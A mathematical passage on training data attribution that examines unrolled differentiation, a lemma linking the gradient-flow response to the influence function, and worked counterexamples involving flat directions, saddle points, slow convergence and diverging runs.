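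An early response can even have the opposite sign from the final one. If θ starts at 14, the response is −5(1 − e^(−t)) + 10te^(−t), which is positive until t is about 1.26. At first the 9 helps pull θ down from 14, so reducing its weight leaves θ higher. Later, θ settles near 4 and the 9 pulls it up, so reducing its weight leaves θ lower.

Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) analyse this kind of behaviour in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, for procedures that converge to a single point. If the distance to that point shrinks by a factor ρ at every step, their bound on the derivative's error after s steps includes a term proportional to sρ^(s−1) times the initial distance. This term can grow before it decays. In the example, gradient descent with step size η has ρ = 1 − η, and its response contains the term −4ηsρ^(s−1), which becomes −4te^(−t) as the steps shrink.

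Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving the early steps out of the derivative. This makes sense when estimating the derivative at the solution, because the early steps only add error. But if we want to know how removing an example would affect a run of a given length, we need to include them.

Like the influence function, unrolled differentiation computes a derivative at ε = 0, so it can miss the effect of removing an example. In the earlier model that fits its two examples exactly, the response to downweighting the second example tends to zero as the run converges, even though removing that example changes the parameters.

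### Why adding up gradient similarities is different

A way to use the training trajectory with less computation is to take the dot product of example k's gradient and the measurement's gradient at each step that uses the example, multiply it by the step size, and add up the results. A large total means that steps on example k tended to move the measurement in one direction. However, the sum omits the factors I − η_t H_t, so it doesn't account for how later training amplifies or cancels those changes.

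For the mean of 1, 2 and 9, with θ starting at 0 and serving as the measurement, the corresponding sum under gradient flow is −5t − 4(1 − e^(−t)). At t = 10 the sum is −54 and still falling by about 5 per unit of time, while the response is −5.00. Near the minimum, the gradient from the 9 is still nonzero, but the gradients from the 1 and the 2 cancel it.

Rescaling the sums wouldn't solve the problem, because the missing factors also affect how examples rank. Suppose two examples each have a constant gradient of 1, one along a direction with curvature 10 and the other along a direction with curvature 0.1. If the measurement is equally sensitive to both directions, the two examples have equal sums. But their responses settle at 0.1 and 10, so the second example has a hundred times the effect of the first.

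### Forward and reverse computation

The simplest way to compute the response is to run the recursion alongside training. Each step needs the product H_t r_t, which automatic differentiation can compute without forming the matrix H_t. The calculation keeps only the current response, a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the run. If the optimiser has its own state, such as the running average of gradients in momentum, the calculation must also track the derivative of that state. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used this forward method on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, differentiating through all 580 training steps.

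The forward method gives one example's effect on every possible measurement. Each additional example, or group of examples to remove together, needs its own response vector. Scoring all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 vectors in one run, or 50,000 runs with one vector each.

Reverse-mode differentiation starts from the measurement instead. Set u_{T−1} = ∇m(θ_T) and work backward through the steps with u_{t−1} = (I − η_t H_t)u_t. Expanding the recursion for r then gives

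∇m·r_T = the sum over all steps t of (η_t N/B)δ_t u_t·∇ℓ_k(θ_t).

The vectors u_t don't depend on k, so one backward pass scores every training example for one measurement. If the measurement is again θ in the three-step run with the order 9, 1, 2, then u is 1 at the last step, ½ at the middle step and ¼ at the first. The responses are 1.125 for the 2, 2.625 for the 1 and −3.375 for the 9, and the last figure matches the forward calculation.

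The backward pass needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. Hara and colleagues stored them all. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, 10,000 steps would need 40 terabytes. The REPLAY algorithm, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), saves only some of the states and recreates the others by rerunning training from the nearest earlier one. It splits the run into segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then divides each segment in the same way, working from the end of the run to the beginning. With ten segments at each level, 10,000 steps need on the order of 40 saved states and 40,000 extra training steps. The rerun has to reproduce the original exactly, so the data order, any random changes to the images and all other randomness must be fixed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses REPLAY for data attribution and reports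 that each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Hara and colleagues tested their reverse method on training sets of 200 examples, small enough to rerun training without each example in turn. They measured agreement between the predicted and true rankings with Kendall's τ, averaged over 100 random choices of training set. For logistic regression on three datasets, τ was between 0.93 and 0.95 for their method and between 0.70 and 0.85 for Koh and Liang's influence function. For a small neural network, τ was 0.45 to 0.75 for their method and 0.27 to 0.54 for Koh and Liang's. The test suits unrolled differentiation, because the true effects came from runs with the same starting point and batches, and training lasted only 5 to 20 passes through the data. Even so, the network results show that the derivative of a run can predict the effect of a full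 removal only moderately well.

They also tried a shortcut that goes back through only the last pass over the data. When they used it to choose examples to remove from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the retrained models improved about as much as with the full method. But in the main experiment, retraining left out the chosen examples only in the last of 20 passes, so it didn't test whether the shortcut misses the effects of earlier passes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* argues that such a shortcut can't measure the effect of data a model saw only early in training, and proposes a method, SOURCE, that approximates the whole run from a few saved checkpoints.

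## The limit of the response under gradient flow

The response equation, dr/dt = −H(θ(t))r + ∇ℓ_k(θ(t)), is easy to solve if the Hessian and the example's gradient stay constant. Along an eigenvector with curvature σ > 0, a gradient component of 1 produces a response of (1 − e^(−σt))/σ, which tends to 1/σ, the value given by the influence formula. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* uses this solution, treating the average Hessian and gradient as constant within each segment of training. In a real run, both change as the parameters move, and some curvatures may be zero. A lemma by Mlodozeniec and colleagues shows that if the parameters converge fast enough, the response still approaches the value given by the influence formula in every direction where the limiting Hessian has nonzero curvature.

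### The lemma

Suppose gradient flow on L takes the parameters from θ(0) to a limit θ\*, and r(t) solves the response equation with r(0) = 0. From here on, H without an argument is the limiting Hessian, the one at θ\*, and g is the example's gradient there, ∇ℓ_k(θ\*). The lemma has four conditions:

- The Hessian of L and the gradient of ℓ_k are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in each between two points is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them.
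- The integral of ‖θ(t) − θ\*‖ over all times from 0 to infinity is finite.
- H is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues.
- g lies in the column space of H.

The conclusion is that

Pr(t) → H⁺g as t → ∞,

where P = HH⁺ is the projection onto the column space of H. The lemma therefore gives the limit of the whole response except for its null-space component.

The integral is the area under a graph of the remaining distance against time, although Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it the length of the trajectory. When gradient flow fits the mean of 1, 2 and 9 from θ = 0, the remaining distance is 4e^(−t) and the area is 4. A distance of 1/(1 + t) also shrinks to zero, but so slowly that the area is infinite, even though the path has length 1.

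### Subtracting the candidate limit

The proof tracks the error x(t) = r(t) − H⁺g and shows that its column-space part vanishes. Write H(t) and g(t) for the Hessian and the example's gradient at θ(t). Since H⁺g is constant, substituting r = x + H⁺g into the response equation gives

dx/dt = −H(t)x + y(t), with y(t) = g(t) − H(t)H⁺g.

The disturbance y(t) pushes the error away from zero. As the run converges, y(t) tends to g − HH⁺g = g − Pg, the null-space part of g, which is zero under the column-space condition. Without that condition, the example would keep pushing the response along a flat direction, where no curvature opposes the push.

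The proof also needs to know how fast the disturbance fades. Let s(t) be the remaining distance ‖θ(t) − θ\*‖, let S be its integral over all time, and let D(t) = H(t) − H. Because g = HH⁺g, we can write

y(t) = (g(t) − g) − D(t)H⁺g.

Let a be the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian and b that of the example's gradient. Then ‖D(t)‖ ≤ a·s(t) and ‖y(t)‖ ≤ c·s(t), where c = b + a‖H⁺g‖. Both bounds have finite integrals, aS and cS.

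### Why the response stays bounded

Splitting H(t) into its limit and the remainder turns the error equation into

dx/dt = −Hx − D(t)x + y(t).

D(t) shrinks to zero, but the product D(t)x might not if x grew quickly enough. So we first need a bound on x.

The rate of change of ‖x‖ is the component of dx/dt along x. The term −Hx cannot make ‖x‖ grow, because x·Hx is never negative when H is positive semidefinite. The other two terms give

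d‖x‖/dt ≤ a·s(t)‖x‖ + c·s(t).

Grönwall's inequality bounds any quantity that grows no faster than this. Let A(t) be the integral of a·s from 0 to t. Multiplying ‖x‖ by e^(−A(t)) cancels the first term on the right, so the product grows at a rate of at most c·s(t) and never exceeds ‖x(0)‖ + cS. Since A(t) is at most aS,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ e^(aS)(‖x(0)‖ + cS).

We write γ for the right-hand side, which doesn't depend on t. Because the response starts at zero, x(0) = −H⁺g. The exponential factor allows for stretches of negative curvature early in the run, and the finite integral limits the total growth they can cause.

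### The column-space part

Let u = Px be the column-space part of the error. H sends the null-space part of x to zero, so Hx = Hu. Projecting the error equation gives

du/dt = −Hu + P(−D(t)x + y(t)).

Let λ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of H. Since u has no null-space component, u·Hu is at least λ‖u‖². Without the projection this step would fail, because the curvature along a null-space direction is zero and no positive λ would work. The projection also never lengthens a vector, so the disturbance has size at most (aγ + c)s(t), and

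d‖u‖/dt ≤ −λ‖u‖ + (aγ + c)s(t).

The curvature damps the error at a rate of at least λ while the disturbance dies away. Pick any small constant δ > 0. Because s(t) tends to zero, there is a time T after which the disturbance stays below δ. From then on, e^(λt)‖u‖ grows at a rate of at most δe^(λt). Integrating from T to t and using ‖u(T)‖ ≤ γ gives

‖u(t)‖ ≤ γe^(−λ(t−T)) + δ/λ.

The first term vanishes as t grows, so the error eventually stays below any number larger than δ/λ. We can make δ as small as we like by choosing a later T, so u(t) tends to zero. Since H⁺g lies in the column space, Pr(t) therefore tends to H⁺g.

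### The null-space part settles too

The lemma also states that the whole response has a limit, but its proof stops after the column-space part. The bounds above supply the missing step.

The null-space part of the response is v = (I − P)r. Its equation has no damping term, because (I − P)H = 0:

dv/dt = (I − P)(−D(t)x + y(t)).

The right-hand side is at most (aγ + c)s(t), so v travels a total distance of at most (aγ + c)S. Because this distance is finite, v converges. A disturbance that only tended to zero wouldn't be enough. For example, 1/t tends to zero but its integral is infinite, so v could drift forever.

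The limiting equation Hr = g does not determine the limit of v. Suppose L = ½θ_1² and ℓ_k = θ_1 + θ_1θ_2. Runs from (1, 0) and (5, 0) both converge to (0, 0), where H has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and g is (1, 0). The influence formula therefore gives (1, 0) for both runs. During training, the example's gradient in the flat direction equals θ_1, which decays from its starting value as e^(−t). Its integral over time is 1 for the first run and 5 for the second, so the responses tend to (1, 1) and (1, 5). Because the two runs end with identical parameters, no formula that uses only the final parameters could give both responses.

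Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020) noted this difficulty in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, an earlier paper on differentiating through optimisers. They point out that when the Hessian isn't invertible, the derivative of a run can come to satisfy the limiting equation without converging to the derivative of the solution. In the notation used here, Hr can tend to g even though r does not tend to H⁺g.

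### How fast the response converges

The bound with δ and T doesn't determine how long a run must be, because T depends on how quickly θ(t) approaches θ\*. But the lemma's conditions restrict that speed more than they seem to.

Near θ\*, the gradient of L is H(θ − θ\*) plus a remainder of size at most ½a·s². The term H(θ − θ\*) lies in the column space of H, so only the remainder can move the parameters along the null space. A distance that shrinks only through a squared term can't shrink faster than about 1/t, so its integral over time is infinite. If a run's distance from θ\* has a finite integral, the run must therefore approach θ\* mainly through the column space, where the distance falls at least as fast as a constant times e^(−λt).

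With that speed, the inequality for ‖u‖ implies that e^(λt)‖u(t)‖ grows at most linearly in t. The error in the column-space part is then at most a constant times

(1 + t)e^(−λt),

and the null-space part approaches its own limit at least as fast as a constant times e^(−λt). The bound with δ and T is looser. Setting T = t/2 in it gives an error of order e^(−λt/2), which decays at half the rate.

The factor of t also appears in the older theory. Ablin and colleagues restate a 1992 theorem by Gilbert about procedures in which every step brings any two points closer together by a factor κ < 1. After t steps, the parameters' error is of order κ^t and the derivative's error is of order tκ^t. In both settings, the factor of t arises because the parameters' error keeps feeding into the derivative while decaying at the same rate as the derivative's own error. The term −4te^(−t) in the earlier response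 for the mean is an exact example. The constant in Mehmood and colleagues' bound is also built like c, with one part for how fast the example-dependent term changes and another that multiplies the curvature's rate of change by the size of the limiting derivative.

The factor of t can make the error grow before it shrinks. In *The Curse of Unrolling*, Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022) found that, for quadratic losses, the step size with the fastest eventual convergence can also cause a long initial period of growth, whose length is proportional to the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. With smaller steps, their bound decreases from the start only if the hyperparameter has no effect on the gradient at the starting point. In data attribution, the hyperparameter is ε, so this requires ∇ℓ_k(θ(0)) = 0, which few examples would meet. In the earlier run that fitted a mean from θ =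 14, the error in the response rose from 5 to 6.07 before it decayed, even with infinitely small steps.

Convergence is slow when λ is small. The earlier two-parameter Hessian has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1) and 0.001 along (1, −1). For a constant example gradient of (2, 0), the influence formula gives (1000.5, −999.5), but the response at t = 100 is only (95.7, −94.7). It comes within 5% of the limit at about t = 3,000.

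### Two worked cases

The simplest check uses a constant Hessian with a flat direction. Let H be the two-by-two matrix whose entries all equal 1, and let the example's gradient be (2, 2), so that

dr/dt = −Hr + (2, 2), with r(0) = (0, 0).

The solution is r(t) = (1 − e^(−2t))(1, 1). Its derivative is 2e^(−2t)(1, 1), which equals the right-hand side because H multiplies (1, 1) by 2. The limit (1, 1) is H⁺(2, 2). The error has length √2·e^(−2t), so it decays at exactly the rate λ = 2. The null-space component stays at zero because (2, 2) is orthogonal to (1, −1).

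The one-parameter loss L = ¼(θ² − 1)² is non-convex, with minima at −1 and 1 and a hump between them. Its second derivative is 3θ² − 1. Suppose the example's gradient is 1 everywhere. A run from θ = 0.1 starts on the hump and ends at 1, where the curvature is 2, so the influence formula gives a response of ½. Values in the table are rounded.

| Time | θ | Curvature | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.97 | 0 |
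| 1 | 0.26 | −0.79 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 3.69 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.41 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.90 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The response climbs to about 3.75, more than seven times its final value, because two runs that start on the hump move apart before they settle into the same valley. The Hessian of this loss isn't Lipschitz over the whole line, but the proof needs that condition only on the region the run crosses.

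This run also shows how loose the bound γ can be. Even if we replace a·s(t) and c·s(t) with the exact sizes of D and y, Grönwall's inequality gives a γ of about 4,000, while the actual error never exceeds 3.25. The bound is so large because it allows for every change in curvature amplifying the error as much as it could. It is good enough to prove convergence, but it is a poor estimate of how large the response gets.

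### A reversed sign

The published lemma wrongly puts a minus sign in front of H⁺∇ℓ_k, and the last line of its proof repeats the mistake. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write A for the negative of the Hessian and b for the example's gradient g. Their proof shows that the column-space part of the error variable r − (−A⁺b) vanishes, so Pr tends to −A⁺b, which equals H⁺g. But the last line gives the limit as A⁺b. The theorem in the main text has the correct sign.

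Setting dr/dt to zero gives Hr = g, and multiplying both sides by H⁺ gives Pr = H⁺g, which confirms the sign. In the two-parameter case, the reversed sign would put the limit at (−1, −1), where dr/dt = −Hr + (2, 2) = (4, 4), so the response would still be changing.

### What the proof does without

The proof does not require the loss to be convex. The curvature can be negative along much of the run, as it is on the hump, as long as H has no negative eigenvalues at the end. The loss also doesn't need a unique minimum, because every quantity in the proof depends only on one run and the point it reaches. H can have zero eigenvalues, because the damping argument applies only to the column space.

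Previous guarantees were narrower. Gilbert's theorem, in the form given by Ablin and colleagues, assumes a procedure that always brings points closer together. Such a procedure can have only one fixed point, so the theorem doesn't apply to a loss with several minima or a flat valley. *Derivatives of Stochastic Gradient Descent in parametric optimization* (2024) extends this kind of result to random batches, but only for strongly convex losses. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use their lemma to prove a version for stochastic gradient descent that doesn't require convexity, but its conditions must hold at every minimum instead of just one.

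The implicit function theorem already describes how a local minimum moves if its Hessian is invertible, even when the loss is not convex, so dropping convexity alone would not have required a new proof. For this reason, Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses. They describe the requirement as a strict local minimum, but the earlier loss θ⁴/4 shows that this is not enough. Their lemma also covers minima with flat directions, where the implicit function theorem does not apply, and it describes the parameters that a particular run produces.

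The lemma also takes the limits in a different order from the classical derivation. The classical derivation finds the minimum for each ε and then differentiates with respect to ε, while the lemma differentiates a run of length t at ε = 0 and then lets t grow. If L has a flat direction, the lemma's limit can exist even when the perturbed loss has no minimum. In the earlier example with L = ½θ_1² and ℓ_k = θ_1 + θ_1θ_2, the response of the run from (1, 0) tends to (1, 1). But for any nonzero ε, the loss L − εℓ_k falls without limit along the curve θ_1 = ε(1 + θ_2). A run on that loss drifts along this curve, with 1 + θ_2 growing roughly as e^(ε²t). The response predicts that θ_2 will settle at about ε, but the drift adds about ε²t, which equals the predicted change by t = 1/ε. The prediction is therefore good only while t is much smaller than 1/ε. Longer runs require smaller changes in weight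 for the lemma's limit to be a reliable prediction, and the lemma puts no lower bound on how small those changes must be. Removing an example fixes ε at 1/N, so the prediction in this example would hold only for training times much shorter than N.

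## What each condition of the limit rules out

The lemma applies to runs that converge quickly to a point where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and the example's gradient lies in its column space. Dropping any one of these conditions can break the link between the response and the influence formula, and some are much easier to defend for neural networks than others. The lemma also requires Lipschitz continuity, which is a mild condition because a run that converges stays in a bounded region, where any loss with continuous third derivatives meets it. Networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, have kinks, so the lemma does not cover them, just as the classical derivation did not cover the support vector machine.

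### Slopes along flat directions

Suppose a dataset has two examples, with losses ℓ₁ = ½θ₁² + θ₂ and ℓ₂ = ½θ₁² − θ₂. The θ₂ terms cancel in the average, so L = ½θ₁², and gradient flow from (a, b) converges exponentially to (0, b). But the gradient of ℓ₁ at that point is (0, 1), which lies entirely in the null space of H. The response equation for the first example separates into

dr₁/dt = −r₁ + ae^(−t) and dr₂/dt = 1,

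so r(t) = (ate^(−t), t). The second example's response is (ate^(−t), −t). The influence formula gives zero for both.

The growing response is correct. Training on L − εℓ₁ moves θ₂ at a constant speed of ε, so removing the first example (ε = ½) shifts θ₂ by t/2, exactly as the response predicts. The component along θ₁ still tends to zero, which is the formula's value. In general, the column-space part still converges to H⁺g if the other conditions hold, because the run's distance from its limit shrinks exponentially while the response grows at most linearly, so the product D(t)x in the proof still vanishes. The column-space condition ensures that the null-space part also has a limit.

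Unlike real losses, these two fall without limit, but the same problem can arise with squared errors. Suppose a model with one parameter θ predicts cos θ for one example and sin θ for another, and both labels are 0. The losses are ½cos²θ and ½sin²θ, and their average is ¼ for every θ. Changing θ makes one prediction better and the other worse. From θ = π/4, the response to the first example at time t is −t/2. In an actual run on L − εℓ₁, θ falls from π/4 to 0 and stops there. A smaller ε slows the run but doesn't change where it ends, so no derivative could describe the eventual change.

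A symmetry shared by L and ℓ_k cannot cause this. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying the weights into a unit by any positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves every output the same. Varying the factor traces a curve through parameter space. If the curve passes through a minimum, all its points are equally good minima, so the gradient of L is zero along it and its direction v satisfies Hv = 0. The loss on example k is also constant along the curve, so ∇ℓ_k·v = 0. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that shared symmetries therefore meet the condition automatically. In the cosine example, shifting θ is a symmetry of L but not of ℓ₁.

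Some flat directions of a network don't come from a symmetry of its architecture, but the condition still holds in two cases. It holds trivially if the model fits every example perfectly, because each ∇ℓ_k is then zero. It also holds for linear models with squared or logistic loss, even when they fit badly. Their curvature along v is an average of terms that are each a positive number times (x_n·v)², so it is zero only if x_n·v = 0 for every example. The condition can therefore fail only when the model is nonlinear and has not fitted every example perfectly, which describes large language models fairly well.

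Eigenvalues near zero may be a bigger concern than exact zeros, though. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes a persistent pattern in trained networks, with a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated large ones. A gradient component along an eigenvector with a tiny nonzero eigenvalue satisfies the column-space condition, but as in the earlier case with an eigenvalue of 0.001, a run may stop long before the response gets near its limit. Early in the run, the response along that eigenvector grows almost linearly, as it would in a flat direction.

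Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, proved an earlier result on flat minima under a stronger condition. They studied how the end point of gradient flow changes with a parameter of the loss, such as ε here. Their example is a loss shaped like a Mexican hat, with a circular valley. The end point moves smoothly if deforming the loss leaves a valley, but jumps if the deformation turns points of the valley into saddle points. Their condition requires the points with zero gradient to form a smooth surface as ε varies, with as many dimensions as the null space of the Hessian plus one for ε. The earlier example of drifting runs, with L = ½θ₁² and ℓ_k = θ₁ + θ₁θ₂, meets the lemma's conditions but fails this one, because for any nonzero ε the perturbed loss has zero gradient only at (0, −1), not along a whole line. Arbel and Mairal need to exclude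 such cases because they differentiate only after letting training finish.

### Saddle points

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, use the loss

L = ½θ₁² + ¼θ₂⁴ − ½θ₂²,

which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle point at the origin. Gradient flow from (1, 0) keeps θ₂ at exactly zero and converges to the saddle. Let ℓ_k = θ₂. The curvature along θ₂ is −1 for the whole run, so dr₂/dt = r₂ + 1 and

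r₂(t) = e^t − 1.

The formula H⁻¹∇ℓ_k gives −1, which has the wrong sign and the wrong size. The explosion reflects a real instability, because training on L − εℓ_k ends near (0, 1) for any small positive ε and near (0, −1) for any small negative ε.

Only starting points on the θ₁ axis lead to this saddle, and a random start has zero probability of lying on a given line. Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any strict saddle, a point with zero gradient and at least one negative Hessian eigenvalue λ. Their result requires the loss's curvature to be bounded in size and the step size η to be less than one over that bound. Near a strict saddle, each step multiplies the displacement from the saddle along λ's eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, which is greater than 1, so only runs on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space stay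 nearby. Steps this small are invertible, so the starting points that reach that surface after any number of steps also have probability zero.

Researchers have since removed most of the restrictions. The first version of the theorem, in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016), required saddle points to be isolated, which symmetries prevent in neural networks, but the 2017 theorem doesn't. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, drop the bound on the step size, proving that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every fixed step size. They also cite similar results for stochastic gradient descent. A point with zero gradient is either a strict saddle or a point where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so for almost every starting point, a run that converges meets the lemma's condition on H.

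That condition doesn't guarantee a minimum. For example, L = θ³/3 has zero gradient and zero curvature at 0, but the loss is lower at every negative θ. Gradient flow converges to 0 from every positive start, so no theorem about random starting points can exclude this point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define their set of local minima by the Hessian test, which would include it. The lemma's condition on speed excludes the run from θ = 1, which follows θ = 1/(1 + t), because the area under that curve is infinite.

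A run that avoids a saddle can still have a large response. Along θ₂, Lee and colleagues' loss has the same shape as the earlier loss with a hump, where the response of a run from 0.1 peaked at about 3.75 before settling at ½. Starting a hundred times closer to the axis, at (1, 0.001), raises the peak to about 385. Musat and Boumal cite a result that gradient descent can take exponentially many steps to get past saddles, even from sets of starting points with positive probability.

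Measurements on language models suggest that real training stops well before the theorems' limit. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked pretraining runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. They always found negative curvature, although the most negative eigenvalue was smaller in magnitude than the largest positive one. When they trained on a fixed quadratic approximation of the loss, taken at a checkpoint, the run diverged at every learning rate, while real training remained stable. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) reports that the Hessians halfway through training and at the end barely differ, and that both have negative eigenvalues. After rescaling by the optimiser's preconditioner, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and considerably larger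 at 1,024.

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports very large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers used a small public text collection and don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on. Still, the three studies make it hard to treat a finished language model as a local minimum of its training loss. The saddle-avoidance theorems make the lemma's condition plausible for a run that continues until it converges, but these models were not trained to convergence.

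### Slow convergence

A run can converge to the only minimum of its loss and still have a response that grows forever. Let L = θ⁴/4 and ℓ_k = θ²/2, and start gradient flow at θ = 1. The solution of dθ/dt = −θ³ is θ = 1/√s, where s = 1 + 2t. The curvature is 3θ² = 3/s and the example's gradient is θ = 1/√s, so the response equation is

dr/dt = −3r/s + 1/√s.

Multiplying by s^(3/2) turns this into d(s^(3/2)r)/dt = s. The integral of s from time 0 is (s² − 1)/4, and therefore

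r(t) = (√s − s^(−3/2))/4.

At the limit, the curvature and the example's gradient are both zero, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the gradient is in its column space, and the formula gives 0. But the response grows like √t. At t = 10,000, θ is 0.007 and the response is 35. For positive ε, the minimum of L − εℓ_k that the run reaches is at θ = √ε. The slope of √ε is infinite at ε = 0, so the formula gives the wrong value for the minimum's rate of change as well as for the run's response.

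Since H is zero here, the entire response is in the null space, and its column-space part is trivially correct. A second parameter can make that part wrong too. Take

L = θ₁⁴/4 + ½(θ₂ − θ₁²)²

with ℓ_k = θ₁²/2. The limiting Hessian at the origin has a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere, so the θ₂ direction is its column space. Late in the run θ₁ behaves as in the one-parameter case, and θ₂ stays very close to θ₁². The response of θ₁² is 2θ₁ times the response of θ₁, which tends to ½. So the response of θ₂ also tends to ½, while the formula gives 0. The growing response along the flat direction has leaked into the curved one, because the Hessian's off-diagonal entries shrink only as fast as the response grows.

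The one-parameter run has a path of length 1, but the area under its remaining distance is infinite, as it was for the earlier distance of 1/(1 + t). Up to time t the area is √s − 1. The area exceeds the path length because it weights each piece of the path by the time at which the run covers that piece. A finite path length is much easier to prove than a finite area, and the proof uses an inequality due to Stanisław Łojasiewicz.

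Let F be the loss minus its value at the limit θ\*. The Łojasiewicz inequality states that near θ\*

‖∇L‖ ≥ C·F^α,

for some C > 0 and some exponent α that is at least ½ and less than 1. It prevents the gradient from vanishing much faster than the loss does. It holds for every analytic loss, meaning one that equals its own Taylor series near each point, which covers many networks with smooth activation functions. Under gradient flow, the parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖ and F falls at the rate ‖∇L‖². By the chain rule, F^(1−α) falls at the rate (1 − α)F^(−α)‖∇L‖², which is at least C(1 − α) times the speed. Integrating over the rest of the run gives

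remaining path length ≤ F^(1−α)/(C(1 − α)).

This is finite for every allowed α, but the speed of convergence depends on α. F falls at a rate of at least C²F^(2α), so it decays exponentially if α = ½. For larger α, the inequality guarantees only that the remaining distance shrinks like t^(−(1 − α)/(2α − 1)). The loss θ⁴/4 has gradient θ³ = (4L)^(3/4), so α is ¾ and the guaranteed rate is 1/√t, which is also the actual rate.

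The exponent is ½ when the loss grows quadratically away from its minima. This means F is at least ½μd², where d is the distance to the nearest minimum and μ is a positive constant. Let v be the step from that minimum to the current point, and let H be the Hessian at that minimum. Close to the valley of minima, F is about ½v·Hv and the gradient is about Hv. Quadratic growth makes the curvature in every direction across the valley at least μ, so ‖Hv‖² ≥ μ(v·Hv), or ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μF up to a small error. F then falls at a rate of about 2μF or more, and the remaining distance decays roughly as e^(−μt), so the area under its curve over time is finite. For ½(θ₁ + θ₂)², F equals d², so μ = 2, which is the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalue.

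Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, prove that for losses with continuous second derivatives, quadratic growth, the inequality with α = ½, and the Morse–Bott property are equivalent. Under the Morse–Bott property, the minima form a smooth surface and the null space of the Hessian contains only directions along that surface. A valley is therefore harmless if the loss curves upward in every direction that leaves it. Zhang (2023), in *Gradient Flow in Morse and Analytic Settings*, adds that near such a valley, the remaining movement along the floor is at most a constant times the square of the distance to the floor.

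Some networks should have the Morse–Bott property. Rebjock and Boumal consider a model that fits all its labels exactly under squared error. Such a model has the property if the matrix of derivatives of its predictions has the same rank at all nearby parameters. It also meets the column-space condition, since each example's gradient is zero. But the formula then gives zero for every example, as it did for the earlier model that fitted its two examples. We can therefore best justify the lemma for networks where its limit does not distinguish one example from another.

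Extra parameters can also eliminate quadratic growth. Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, study models that learn a matrix as a product XXᵀ. If X has exactly as many columns as the rank of the target matrix, the squared error decays exponentially in the number of steps T. With more columns, it shrinks no faster than a constant times 1/T², because the redundant part of X decays slowly. The smallest case is a model that predicts θ² when the correct answer is 0. Its loss is ½θ⁴, twice the quartic loss above. *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (2025) attributes the slowdown to the failure of gradient dominance, another name for the inequality with α = ½.

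Xiong and colleagues also found that learning the matrix as a product FGᵀ of two separate factors restores exponential convergence. In the smallest case the model predicts fg and the loss is ½f²g². Gradient flow keeps f² − g² constant. If that constant is a positive number c, the run ends at f = √c and g = 0, where the curvature along g is c. The rate depends on how unequal the factors were at the start, so small initial weights make it slow. This is mildly encouraging for neural networks, whose successive layers usually have separate weights. But no theorem guarantees quadratic growth at the point where a large network's training would end, and the cluster of eigenvalues near zero means that even exponential convergence could take far longer than any real run. (Bayesian influence functions, which don't invert the Hessian, are one alternative for minima without quadratic growth.)

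### Runs with no finite limit

The lemma also needs the parameters to converge. *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) presents evidence that a network's weights are still making large movements through flat regions when its loss seems to have converged. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from findings that the weights of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent often oscillate indefinitely.

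Even without randomness in training, the parameters may not converge. In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) prove that for fully connected networks with common smooth activations, gradient flow either converges to a point with zero gradient or makes the parameters diverge to infinity while the loss levels off. If a large enough network learns a polynomial of degree two or more from enough data, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, and the parameters diverge in any run that starts with a low enough loss. They also trained networks with ordinary optimisers, including on MNIST digits, and saw the parameters grow as the loss fell. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, prevents this divergence.

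Classifiers give the simplest example. When some setting of the parameters classifies every training example correctly, a linear classifier with logistic loss can always lower its loss by scaling those parameters up. With one example and one parameter, the loss is L = ℓ_k = log(1 + e^(−θ)), and gradient flow from θ = 0 satisfies

dθ/dt = 1/(1 + e^θ), so θ + e^θ = t + 1.

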